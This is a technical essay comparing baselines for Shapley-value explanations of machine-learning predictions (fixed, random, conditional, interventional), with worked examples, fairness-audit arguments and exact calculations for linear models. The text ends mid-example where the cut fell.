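# Baselines for Shapley-value explanations: whether any one is always best, and how to measure where each falls short

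## What a baseline does in a Shapley-value explanation

A Shapley-value explanation divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a bank's model puts one loan applicant's risk of default at 0.7, while the average applicant gets 0.4. The explanation gives a number to each thing the bank knows about the applicant (income might get +0.25, savings +0.1 and age −0.05), and these numbers add up to the 0.3 difference. Practitioners call the inputs features and this division feature attribution. The method treats the model as a black box, only feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, so it works for a linear regression, a forest of decision trees or a large neural network.

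Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, given what every smaller group of them could have earned. When Shapley values are used to explain a model's prediction, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The calculation needs the model's output with some features left out, but a model built to take an age, an income and a savings balance will not run without all three. Whoever computes the explanation has to fill in the missing values, and what they use is the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the attributions, sometimes enough to reorder the features, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. Several baselines are in common use, and it is far from obvious that any one of them is best for every purpose.

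### The formula and its properties

A coalition S is a set of features treated as present, at the values they really have in the case at hand. The rest are absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are present, so v(∅) is the output with nothing known, and v of the full set is the actual prediction f(x). Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order. Each feature moves the expected output when its turn comes, and that move is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of feature i, written φ_i, is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give this version alongside an equivalent one that sums over coalitions:

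φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which the members of S, and no other features, come before i.

With two features there are only two orders. If feature 1 comes first, it contributes v(1) − v(∅). If it comes second, it contributes v(1,2) − v(2). The average is

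φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(∅) + v(1,2) − v(2)]

and φ2 is the same with the labels swapped. Of the four terms, only v(1,2) comes from the model and the input alone. The other three each involve at least one absent feature, so they depend on the baseline. The proportion gets worse as features multiply. Twenty features make 1,048,576 coalitions, and all but one of them need filling in. Software usually samples some of the orders instead of working through them all.

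Four properties account for most of the formula's appeal.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅), the prediction minus the average (or reference) prediction. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that this already holds for any single order, because the moves start at v(∅), end at f(x), and everything in between cancels.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same attribution.
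- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The explanation of an average of ten models is therefore the average of ten explanations.
- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero.

Shapley's rule is the only one with all four properties, which is a large part of why people trust it. However, the uniqueness theorem identifies a single way to split the payoffs only once someone has specified the value function, which gives what each coalition earns. It doesn't determine how to choose that function. As Sundararajan and Najmi observe, people can cite the same theorem in support of several incompatible methods.

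The dummy property needs particular care, because it comes in two strengths. The theorem only guarantees zero to a feature that never changes v. Users care about a feature that never changes f, the model itself, and Sundararajan and Najmi define the property that way. Whether the theorem's guarantee carries over to the model depends on the baseline. (The names vary too: the property also appears in the literature as "sensitivity", "insensitivity" and "null player".)

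### Four ways to fill the empty slots

Most models require a value for every feature, so Shapley's formula can't be applied to them directly. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) uses the term "lift" for a rule that extends the model to subsets of its inputs. Some early work instead trained a separate model for every subset of features. That takes 2ⁿ models for n features, and the resulting numbers describe all of these models together, when the applicant wants to know about the one that turned her down. The baselines below all keep the one trained model and fill in the missing feature values.

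Suppose an applicant is 22, earns $24,000 and has $80,000 in savings. In the coalition where only savings are present, let T be the set of absent features, age and income. The model receives savings of $80,000, but we still have to choose values for age and income.

A fixed baseline takes the missing values from one chosen reference input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_T)

If r is the average applicant, the model might score a 41-year-old with an income of $55,000 and savings of $80,000. For tables of this kind, *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, a page of Amazon's AWS documentation, suggests the mean or median for numerical features and the most common value for categories. If the user supplies no reference, AWS's software derives one by clustering the data. For images the usual reference is a black picture, and for text it may be an empty string or a mask token. The approach takes little compute,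 since each coalition needs only one call to the model.

A random baseline replaces the single reference with draws from the data, made without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_T)], with X_T drawn from the data as a whole

The model now scores $80,000 in savings together with the age and income of one applicant after another, such as a 58-year-old with a $70,000 income and then a 19-year-old student with no income. Age and income come from the same person, so only their link with savings is broken. The model can therefore end up scoring an off-distribution input, a combination of feature values that does not occur in the data. Some variants break more links. One older method draws each absent feature separately from its own column, and another appears to draw uniformly over all possible values.

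A conditional baseline draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

For the applicant above, that means the ages and incomes of people who also have about $80,000 in savings, who will mostly be older and better paid, so the combinations stay realistic. But this method requires estimating the distribution for every coalition, and few datasets contain enough near-matches to do that directly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) lists multivariate normal distributions, copulas and autoencoders among the tools researchers have tried. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) applies the same distinction to words, using the film review "plot is fun but confusing". When "confusing" is absent, conditional sampling replaces it with a word that suits the rest of the sentence, such as "vague"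 or "brief", while a random draw might supply almost any word.

An interventional baseline draws the absent features as they would be if someone had set the present ones by acting on the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Judea Pearl's do( ) notation, from the study of causation, distinguishes setting a value from merely observing it. Suppose that age affects income, income affects savings, and nothing runs the other way. Then paying $80,000 into people's accounts changes neither their age nor their salary, so the draws for this coalition match those of the random baseline. If the coalition contains only the income of $24,000, setting everyone's income to that level would lower their savings but leave their ages unchanged, so only the savings are drawn from a different distribution. A conditional baseline would shift both savings and age, because people on $24,000 tend to be young.

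All of this requires a causal model. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, concedes that complete causal information is almost never available and uses partial orderings instead, for example one that puts age and sex first, then income and savings, then credit.

The random, conditional and interventional baselines are the same if the features are statistically independent and none of them causes another, but in real data the baselines usually differ.

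### Two meanings of "interventional"

The literature uses the word "interventional" for two different baselines, and their history helps to tell them apart. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko were among the first to apply Shapley values to single predictions, and Lu credits their 2014 paper with random filling-in. The method became popular after Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that Lundberg and Lee initially defined v(S) by conditioning on the observed features, which is a conditional baseline. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the random baseline, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Later papers therefore classify SHAP differently. Watson cites it as an example of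 the random baseline, while Chen, Janizek and colleagues cite it as an example of the conditional one.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) then argued that the supposed approximation was the right quantity. They distinguish a real person's features from the inputs to a program. A change in someone's income may well change their savings, but overwriting the program's income input leaves its savings input unchanged. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, so the do( ) expression reduces to E[f(x_S, X_T)], which is the random baseline. Chen and colleagues call the Shapley value computed with this baseline "interventional".

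Watson and Lu use "interventional" for effects in the world. Heskes and colleagues compute the same quantity but call their values "causal" because "interventional" already had another meaning. The two meanings coincide in one special case, which Chen, Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote. In that case the causal graph is "flat", meaning that no feature influences any other.

The confusion persists in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field that labels the random baseline "marginal (interventional)" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). If a paper reports interventional Shapley values without a causal graph or causal ordering, it almost certainly used the random baseline. It is clearer to reserve "interventional" for the version that needs causal knowledge and call the other "random" or "marginal". Which version people should use is a separate dispute.

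### One prediction, several answers

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Let f(x1, x2) be logical AND, which equals 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The task is to explain the prediction f(1,1) = 1.

With the reference (0,0), the model receives (0,0) when neither feature is revealed, (1,0) when only x1 is revealed, and (0,1) when only x2 is revealed. It returns 0 in all three cases. When both are revealed, it receives (1,1) and returns 1. So φ1 = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = ½, and φ2 is the same. The features share the credit equally, as one might expect of a model that treats them alike.

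If the reference is (1,0) instead, the model receives (1,0) when nothing is revealed and returns 0. Revealing x1 changes nothing, because the reference already has x1 = 1, so v(1) = 0. Revealing x2 turns the input into (1,1), so v(2) = 1. Then φ1 = ½[0 − 0 + 1 − 1] = 0 and φ2 = ½[1 − 0 + 1 − 0] = 1, so x2 now gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first reference lacks both features, which contribute equally to the change in output, while this one lacks only x2, which accounts for the whole change.

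In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) illustrate this model with a moving company that hires only men (x1) who are good lifters (x2). In their imaginary applicant pool, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. They also prove that the Shapley values for a random baseline equal the average of the fixed-baseline values over the references in the pool. This result verifies the random row of the table below. The 10% of references at (0,0) give (½, ½), the 40% at (1,0) give (0, 1), and the 50% at (1,1), which are identical to the input, give (0, 0). The weighted average is (0.05, 0.45).

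| Source of the absent values | x1 (male) | x2 (good lifter) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed reference (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random baseline | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Random, each feature drawn separately | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Uniform over all four combinations | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Conditional baseline | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.5 |
| Interventional baseline, if x1 affects x2 | 0.078 | 0.422 | 0.5 |

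Merrick and Taly do not compute the interventional row, but it follows from the same probabilities if we assume that sex affects lifting ability and that the two have no common cause. Every row satisfies efficiency, but the sums differ because v(∅) differs. The model's average output is 0.5 over the real pool but 0.25 if all four combinations are equally likely.

In the random row, being male gets a ninth as much credit as lifting, even though the model requires both. Nine in ten applicants in the pool are men, so being a man does little to set this applicant apart. Merrick and Taly regard the imbalance as an artifact of the data. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar case, find it perfectly sensible because a value further from the average should get more credit when the aim is to explain a departure from the average.

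Averaging over references can also hide information. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. Averaged over the full data, the hour of the day got an attribution of only 3. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references, the hour got the largest attribution of any feature by absolute value. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the attributions nearly cancelled in the average.

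The same example shows how imprecise estimates from small samples can be. With 100 random references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. At the time, the official implementation of KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP algorithm, warned users if they used more than 100 references.

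## Arguments that the right baseline depends on the question

Every row of the moving-company table follows correctly from its own baseline, so we can't choose between the rows by checking the arithmetic. Choosing one requires an argument about what an explanation is for. Four groups of researchers made such arguments in 2019 and 2020, and each arrived at a different baseline.

### Four cases for a single winner

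Janzing and colleagues defend the random baseline because they want to know what a program does with its inputs, and an analyst can overwrite one input without changing the others. This requires knowing only one thing about causes, that the inputs cause the output. The calculation stays the same even if family wealth, which the bank never records, raises both income and savings.

By this standard, the conditional baseline fails in a simple case. Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the data, with both equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1), the prediction is 1 and the average is ½. The random baseline gives x1 the whole difference of ½. The conditional baseline gives each feature ¼, because x2 predicts the output as well as x1 does, even though the model does not use x2. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that estimating conditional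 distributions more accurately brings SHAP closer to the wrong quantity.

The case for the conditional baseline starts from the unrealistic inputs that the random baseline creates. Features often rise and fall together, so real inputs occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows random filling-in combining some of a handwritten digit's pixels with pixels from other images, which produces pictures nobody would draw. The model never trained on anything like them, so its outputs there may be erratic, which would make an average over them unreliable. A defender of the random baseline can correctly reply that the program still computes these outputs, but the attribution then partly reflects behaviour that no real applicant will ever encounter.

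Frye and colleagues' second argument is that the random baseline can let a developer conceal a model's use of sex. If the other inputs jointly reveal a person's sex, the developer can rewrite the model to reconstruct sex from them and ignore the sex field. The model's outputs for real people stay the same, but the random baseline now assigns sex zero importance. To demonstrate this, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when the recorded sex changed. The retrained network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Under the random baseline, the overall importance of sex fell to zero. The conditional baseline explained both networks similarly because it evaluates a model only on realistic inputs, where the two networks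 barely differ.

If a model has learned the true probability of an outcome, the conditional v(S) is the probability of that outcome given the features in S, and the attributions describe how informative each feature is. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, predicting LSD use from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They trained 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional attributions for a single model. One could count this agreement for or against conditional attributions, since an applicant who wants to know about the one model that turned her down has little use for a summary of 1,024 others.

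Heskes and colleagues want attributions to capture a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other features. That leads to the interventional baseline. It differs from the conditional one because causes have a direction and correlations don't. Take the earlier chain in which age affects income and income affects savings, and consider two models that each use a single feature. The definitions of the three baselines determine which features can receive credit:

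| The model uses only | Random | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Savings | All three | All three |
| Age | Age | All three | Age |

In the second row, the interventional baseline gives savings no credit, because giving someone money can't make them older. The conditional baseline still gives savings credit, because a large balance is evidence of age.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference, partly because, when data are sparse, the conditional baseline can give features equal credit regardless of how the model uses them. Suppose no other applicant has exactly this applicant's age in days, income or bank balance. Conditioning on any one of these leaves only her own record, so v(S) reaches the final prediction as soon as the first feature is added. Each feature comes first equally often, so all three get equal credit. Averaging over people with similar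 values avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar those people must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to decide that.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that using a fixed reference is the only method with a certain list of properties. It also needs no distribution and lets the user choose the comparison. For example, someone refused a loan probably wants to hear about things she can change, and if the reference has the same age as she does, age gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing and interpreting a reference takes effort, and that sometimes no reference is more compelling than another. They suggest the random baseline for those situations, so even their own recommendation depends on the circumstances.

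### A conflict over unused features

Both sides of this argument use fairness audits as an example. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that must not use a certain feature and doesn't. The conditional baseline may still give that feature substantial credit, leading an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to it. In their practical example, a linear model of diabetes progression ignores seven of its ten features, yet all seven received non-zero conditional attributions. Frye and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which the random baseline gives sex zero credit and the auditor clears a model whose outputs depend on sex indirectly.

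I think both warnings are sound, because whether the program uses the sex field is a separate question from whether its outputs carry information about sex. A conditional attribution to sex also doesn't prove discrimination, since a model that uses income for good reasons will produce one if men and women in the data have different incomes. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a mortality model fitted to health data on 25,535 people. Body mass index received conditional credit through its correlation with features such as waist size, even though they had left it out of the model. They note that this could help expose a model that relies on a forbidden feature through substitutes, although a simple correlation check could do so as well.

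No baseline can satisfy both sides. In the earlier data, where x2 is a copy of x1, the models f = x1 and g = x2 give identical outputs on every input that occurs. Janzing and colleagues require that an unused feature get zero, so x2 gets zero in f and x1 gets zero in g. Frye and colleagues hold that models that agree on all realistic data should get the same explanation. Together these requirements force both attributions to zero in both models, but efficiency requires the attributions for (1,1) to add up to ½. We therefore have to give up one of the three requirements, and which one we should give up depends on what we want to learn.

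### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the right baseline depends on the question. They distinguish attributions that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data", and argue that neither kind is right in general.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first case with a bank that refuses someone a loan. The bank used a particular model to make the decision, so a feature absent from that model can't have contributed, and the random baseline is appropriate. Their example of the second is research on acute myeloid leukaemia, where biologists want to know which genes determine a patient's response to a drug. The fitted model is only a means of finding those genes, and many other models might have described the data equally well. If two genes are closely correlated and the model happens to use only one, the other may still be worth testing in the laboratory.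 The conditional baseline divides credit between them. In their experiments on the two cases, the random baseline did better on the loans and the conditional baseline did better on the genes.

They think being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI, because people usually want to explain the model itself. They also suggest that future work might avoid the choice between the two aims by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors.

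Watson says that none of the random, conditional and interventional baselines is generally better, more useful or more widely applicable than the others, and that each correctly answers a different question. He bases this on pragmatism, the view that explanations can be more or less appropriate depending on who wants them and why. He rejects both what he calls objectivism, the idea that an explanation's quality is independent of its context, and relativism, the idea that any explanation is as good as any other. For example, the same model might score two loan applicants with identical records, each of whom could improve their score by getting more education or by saving more. If one wants to return to school and the other would rather save, the most useful explanation differs between them. Watson builds an algorithm on this idea.

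Watson's guidance on baselines depends on whether the explanation concerns the model or the wider system that produced the data. When an auditor only wants to find out what a model has learned, he recommends the random baseline, even if it creates impossible people such as teenage grandmothers. Regulators may have good reason to care how a deployed model handles unusual inputs. He recommends the conditional baseline when impossible inputs would unfairly penalise the model, particularly if the analyst can estimate the joint distribution well and causal relations are unknown or hardly apply, as in image classification. For scientific discovery and for planning actions, he recommends the interventional baseline, because both depend on how the world would respond to an intervention.

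These heuristics leave room for disagreement even among people who accept that the right baseline depends on the question. Chen and colleagues would use the random baseline for the refused loan applicant. Watson treats advice on changing a decision as a causal problem, citing a result by Karimi and colleagues that advice without causal information is guaranteed to work only if the features she changes don't influence anything else. But getting a better-paid job would probably change her savings too. When she asks "Why was I refused?", she could mean which entries on the form led to the refusal, or what she should do over the next year. The two recommendations are compatible if we treat these as separate questions.

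Auditing is a similarly ambiguous purpose. Watson chooses the random baseline to audit an approximation of COMPAS, a tool that US judges use to assess the risk of reoffending. But race received more credit under the interventional baseline, and he attributes the difference to indirect effects of race that the random baseline can't detect. An auditor concerned about those effects would need to use the interventional baseline and defend the causal assumptions behind it. So a purpose such as auditing or recourse narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't always settle it.

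### Whether the split counts against Shapley explanations

A harsher reading is that a method with several incompatible versions is a poor method. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley explanations in general fail to do what their users want. Their mathematical objection is that applying Shapley values to features brings in formal properties that may not match what we expect of an explanation. They also compare Shapley explanations with established accounts of what people look for in an explanation, and conclude that they fall short. They advise against using the method except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

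Chen and colleagues say this critique treats the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem. They reply that each approach is meaningful in its proper context. I think this is a good answer to the worry about multiplicity, since a mean and a median also differ and that doesn't make averages useless. It is a weaker answer to the point about what people look for, because even with the right baseline, a loan applicant may not be able to use a list of signed numbers.

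The two positions are closer in practice than they first appear. Kumar and colleagues allow Shapley values where the interpretation is clear, and Chen and colleagues ask people to choose the baseline that gives them the interpretation they need. They disagree mostly about the default. Kumar and colleagues want analysts to avoid the method unless they can say what the numbers mean, whereas Chen and colleagues expect the random baseline to work in most cases.

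### Three meanings of "no best baseline"

People who say that there is no best baseline may have any of three claims in mind:

- No baseline fits every question.
- Even for one question, no baseline wins on every measure.
- Nobody can prove that any baseline is best.

The evidence for these arguments differs a lot, and a definition of dominance helps in judging it. One baseline dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and measure under consideration, and better on at least one. A single loss refutes dominance if it is larger than sampling noise and the measure suits the task. If the conditional baseline beats the random one in ninety-nine comparisons and has such a loss in the hundredth, it doesn't dominate, though it may still be the sensible default.

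The best-supported claim is that no baseline suits every question. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the random and conditional baselines each outperform the other at least once. But showing that no baseline is always best requires finding, for every candidate, a question on which it falls short. The interventional baseline falls short when the question is which fields a program uses, since in the table above it credits age in a model that uses only savings.

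The gene model in Chen and colleagues' experiment was linear. In a linear model, the random baseline gives feature i an attribution of β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i its average. A fixed reference placed at the averages gives the same attributions, so it would also have done worse than the conditional baseline. No fixed reference can give a nonzero attribution to a gene that the model doesn't use.

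One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that some of the questions count. Someone who thinks a model explanation should only describe the model can dismiss the gene experiment as a misuse of the tool. Janzing and colleagues' position seems closest to this. The random baseline might then still be the best choice for every question in this narrower set.

Whether one baseline can be best on every measure for a single question is an empirical matter, and it depends on what we count as a measure. If computing time counts, it is easy to find cases where a baseline is better on one measure and worse on another. In the gene experiment, preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues got similar results by fitting a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, which took seconds, and then using the random baseline. Accuracy can also change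 which baseline does better, because the conditional baseline may be the right target for some question while its estimates, from a small dataset with many features, are worse than those of a cruder method.

A baseline can be proved best when the question is precise enough to determine the answer. Suppose we want the best guess at the model's output from the present features alone, and we score guesses by their average squared error. The conditional expectation minimises that error, so the conditional baseline is optimal. Frye and colleagues use this score to compare methods. On the drug survey, where they could read the conditional distributions directly from the data, the error was 0.0436 for the conditional baseline and 0.0634 for the random one. Similarly, anyone who wants the average effect of overwriting some inputs, with the rest drawn from the population, has already specified the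 random baseline. Neither argument shows that the person receiving the explanation was asking that particular question.

Lu's 2025 paper can therefore accept that no common baseline is best in every setting and still look for an optimal one without contradiction. Lu aims only to stop the replacement for a missing word from pushing the model towards a particular label. A replacement could be optimal for that purpose but a poor choice for an auditor or a biologist.

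### What authors should report about the baseline

If the right baseline depends on the question, readers need to know which one an author used. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey start from the position that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They say a researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without giving the value function has reported an underdetermined quantity. Apparent disagreements between methods can have the same cause. Sarpong and Commey recommend that before concluding that two methods really disagree, researchers check that both explain the same output and features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure the approximation error in each.

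They propose a ten-item reporting checklist, of which four items bear directly on the baseline:

- The reference: for a fixed baseline, which input the author chose (zeros, the mean, a blurred image); for a distribution, where the samples came from and how many there were.
- The value function: random, conditional, single-reference or something else.
- The mathematical properties that hold, and those that fail, under that choice.
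- The known failure modes that could affect this particular dataset.

Sarpong and Commey's worked example is a tree-based model of credit risk with 14 features. In a short paragraph, they report that values for absent features came from 1,000 training records, that the baseline was random (they call it "interventional"), and that the calculation was exact, so there was no sampling error from the choice of coalitions. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and that the random baseline understates the two features' joint effect. For tables like this one, they suggest reporting the random baseline by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

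They offer the checklist as a proposal, and the field hasn't ratified it. It would make many published attributions easier to interpret and reproduce. Its first block, "Specifying the Question", covers the model, its output, the features and the reference. But none of the ten items covers who wants the explanation or how they intend to use it. On Watson's account, a reader would need that information to judge whether the author chose the right baseline.

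## Exact calculations on small models

It is hard to judge how much the choice of baseline matters for a large model. Nobody knows the true conditional distributions, so a strange attribution may come from a bad estimate of them. When a model has only two features and their distribution is known, nothing has to be estimated, so any strange attribution must come from the baseline.

### Linear models

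Take a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = b + β1x1 + … + βnxn. Under the random baseline, each absent feature contributes its coefficient times its average:

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} β_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} β_j μ_j

Revealing feature i replaces β_i μ_i with β_i x_i and leaves every other term alone. The change is the same whichever features came before it, so averaging over the orders has no effect, and the result is the formula used earlier for the gene model:

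φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i)

Correlations between features don't appear anywhere in this formula. They do under the conditional baseline, where an absent feature contributes what we would expect it to be, given the features already revealed. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, quote the value function from earlier work by Aas and colleagues:

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} β_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} β_j E[X_j | x_S]

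Revealing a person's income now also changes the expected value of her savings, if her savings have not been revealed yet. If her savings were revealed earlier, they already changed the expected value of her income, so revealing her income adds less.

Two features are enough to see the effect. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is ρ, and that b = 0. For such features, E[X2 | x1] = ρx1 and E[X1 | x2] = ρx2. The four values are:

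- v(∅) = 0
- v(1) = β1x1 + ρβ2x1
- v(2) = β2x2 + ρβ1x2
- v(1,2) = β1x1 + β2x2

Putting these into φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(∅) + v(1,2) − v(2)], and doing the same for φ2, gives

φ1 = β1x1 + ½ρ(β2x1 − β1x2)

φ2 = β2x2 + ½ρ(β1x2 − β2x1)

The leading terms are the random-baseline attributions. The remaining terms are equal and opposite, so the conditional baseline moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the same pair of formulas and finds the extra terms difficult to interpret. They do have a reading, though. When x1 comes first, it collects ρβ2x1 for what it reveals about x2. When it comes second, it loses ρβ1x2, because x2 has already revealed that much about it. Each happens in half of the orders, hence the ½. (Rozenfeld only specifies the means, variances and correlation. The formulas also require the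 expected value of each feature to be a linear function of the other, which holds for normal features but not in general.)

Chen and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of normally distributed features. The attributions are fixed matrices multiplied by the averages and by the input. Computing the matrices requires going through every coalition, but only once per dataset. Each explanation then takes a few matrix multiplications.

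They also give a three-feature example, f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the input (1,1,1), with every average at zero. The random baseline gives (1, 2, 3) whatever the correlations are. If only x2 and x3 are correlated, at 0.8, the formulas above give (1, 2.4, 2.6) for the conditional baseline. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional baseline gives about (1.84, 2.00, 2.16). These last three values are so close together that a reader could hardly tell from them that the coefficient of x3 is three times that of x1.

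### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The next model, f = x1, ignores x2. For the input (1,1) with ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. Every baseline gives v(1) = 1, because x1 alone determines the output, but the baselines give different values for v(2), the expected output when only the unused feature is present.

| Baseline | v(2) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
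| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interventional, X1 causes X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional, a shared cause affects both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional, X2 causes X1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under the conditional baseline, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8. The model doesn't use x2, but x2 is credited with 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for an average of 0.4. Body mass index received credit in the same way in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. At the less typical input (1,−1), by contrast, x2 gets −0.4 and x1 gets 1.4, more than the whole prediction, because learning that x2 = −1 lowers the expected value of x1.

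As ρ approaches 1, the split at (1,1) approaches ½ each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a sensitive feature and a harmless one that tracks it perfectly, which must receive equal conditional credit. Adding more copies dilutes the credit further. If the table has ten identical columns and the model uses only one, whichever column comes first in an ordering determines the output, so each gets a tenth of the credit. An analyst could therefore shrink a feature's importance by adding near-duplicates to the explanation, without changing the model.

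The interventional rows depend on the causal structure, which the data can't determine because all three structures are compatible with the same correlation. Heskes and colleagues work through the linear case for each causal structure. With general coefficients, each structure keeps or drops each of the two parts of the conditional transfer. If X1 causes X2, ½ρβ2x1 moves from x2 to x1, and the other part disappears. If X2 causes X1, only ½ρβ1x2 moves, from x1 to x2. With a shared cause, both parts disappear and the result is the same as the random one. If each feature affects the other, both parts remain and the result is the same as the conditional one.

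One of their examples shows why such a transfer can be useful. Let x1 be the season, x2 the temperature, and f = x2 a model of bicycle rentals that depends only on temperature. Suppose an October day and a December day both have the average temperature, x2 = 0, but their season scores are 0.5 and −1. The random baseline gives both features zero on both days. With ρ = 0.8 and season causing temperature, the interventional baseline gives season +0.2 and temperature −0.2 in October, and season −0.4 and temperature +0.4 in December. These attributions reflect that the same temperature is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues saw the same contrast in a model trained on rentals in Washington, for two days in 2012 at about 13°C. The random baseline gave almost identical explanations for the two days, while the interventional baseline gave different ones.

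Rozenfeld uses the two-feature case to argue more generally against the conditional baseline. One proposal in the literature is to count only orders that reveal causes before their effects. If X1 causes X2, the example above then gives (1, 0). If X2 causes X1, it gives (0.2, 0.8). The average of the two is (0.6, 0.4), exactly what the conditional baseline gives. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional baseline is fundamentally flawed because it introduces spurious causal links in both directions and averages them, confusing correlation with causation.

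The arithmetic is right, but it would hold for any value function, because a two-feature Shapley value is by definition the average over the two orders. The causal interpretation comes from reading each order as a causal direction. 0.4 is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants to know how much x2 reveals about the prediction, since that involves no claim about causes. The objection does apply to anyone who reads 0.4 as the effect of changing x2.

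Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, apply the model f = x1 to two yes/no features. Each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two agree 70% of the time. For the input (1,1), the conditional attributions are 0.4 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. In a courtroom version, x1 is a previous conviction for reoffending and x2 is race, and the convict needs to see that the model does not use race directly. In a hospital version, x1 is a high heart rate and x2 is obesity. Michiels et al. think obesity should get some credit here, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

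They solve this by splitting each conditional attribution into a direct part and a dependence part. The direct part is the effect of inserting the feature's value while the absent features keep the distribution they already had, and the dependence part is the effect of the change in that distribution. Here the 0.4 for x1 is entirely direct and the 0.1 for x2 is entirely due to dependence, so both audiences can find what they need in one chart. The hospital reading still holds only if weight affects heart rate. If a third condition caused both, the dependence part would still be 0.1, but dieting would have no effect. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations are more intuitive than correlations, but use the conditional baseline because causal knowledge is often missing.

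An attribution of zero can also mislead. Mougan and colleagues let X1 take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability and set X2 = X1². The model is β0 + β1x1, so it doesn't use x2. The conditional attribution of x2 is ½β1E[X1 | x2], which is zero because the positive and negative values of x1 cancel for either value of x2. But x2 determines whether the prediction lies |β1| or 2|β1| from β0. The conditional baseline misses this dependence because it only detects dependence that shifts the average prediction. If x2 were a protected characteristic, an auditor who relied on its conditional attribution would wrongly conclude that the predictions were unrelated to it.

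### Credit that comes from impossible inputs

The random baseline did well on f = x1 because that model behaves simply everywhere. Its weakness appears when the model behaves differently on inputs that never occur. Go back to Janzing and colleagues' data, in which x1 and x2 are always equal and each is 1 half the time. Add to f = x1 a term that vanishes whenever the features agree:

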